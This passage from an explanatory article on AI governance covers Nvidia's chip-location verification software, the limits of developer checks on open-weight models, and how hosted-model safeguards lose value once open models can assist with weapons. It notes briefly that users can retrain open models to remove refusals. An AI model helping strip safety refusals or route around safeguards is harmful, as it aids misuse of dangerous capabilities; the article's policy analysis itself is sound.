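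Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where chips are. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers there now face a new layer of compliance, though he would accept the software if it helped them get chips.

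### Models that run on the user's own machine

Client checks don't work for open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's server. The developer therefore has no logins to protect or requests to refuse. It can attach a licence to the download, but it would learn of a breach only if someone published the result. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

This hardly matters for a pricing rule, because a subscriber who moves to an open-weight model is no longer a customer and no longer uses the developer's computers. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* recommends a local model as one possible fallback for people whose tools might stop working.

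For dangerous uses, the value of a hosted model's safeguards depends heavily on what the best open-weight models can do. If open-weight models cannot give useful help with a weapon, the safeguards protect against everyone who lacks a more capable source. Once an open-weight model can give that help, the safeguards only divert determined people to it, and developers of hosted models cannot prevent this by improving their own checks.

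Openness also has safety benefits. A letter that Simon Willison discusses on his weblog argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while many researchers can examine an open model and find its faults. Security researchers make the same objection to closed clients. But openness does not help once someone has found a dangerous ability, because nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded.

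Chip controls affect open-weight models only indirectly. They may slow the companies that train the largest models and might limit who can run them at scale, but they don't restrict models that fit on hardware people already own.
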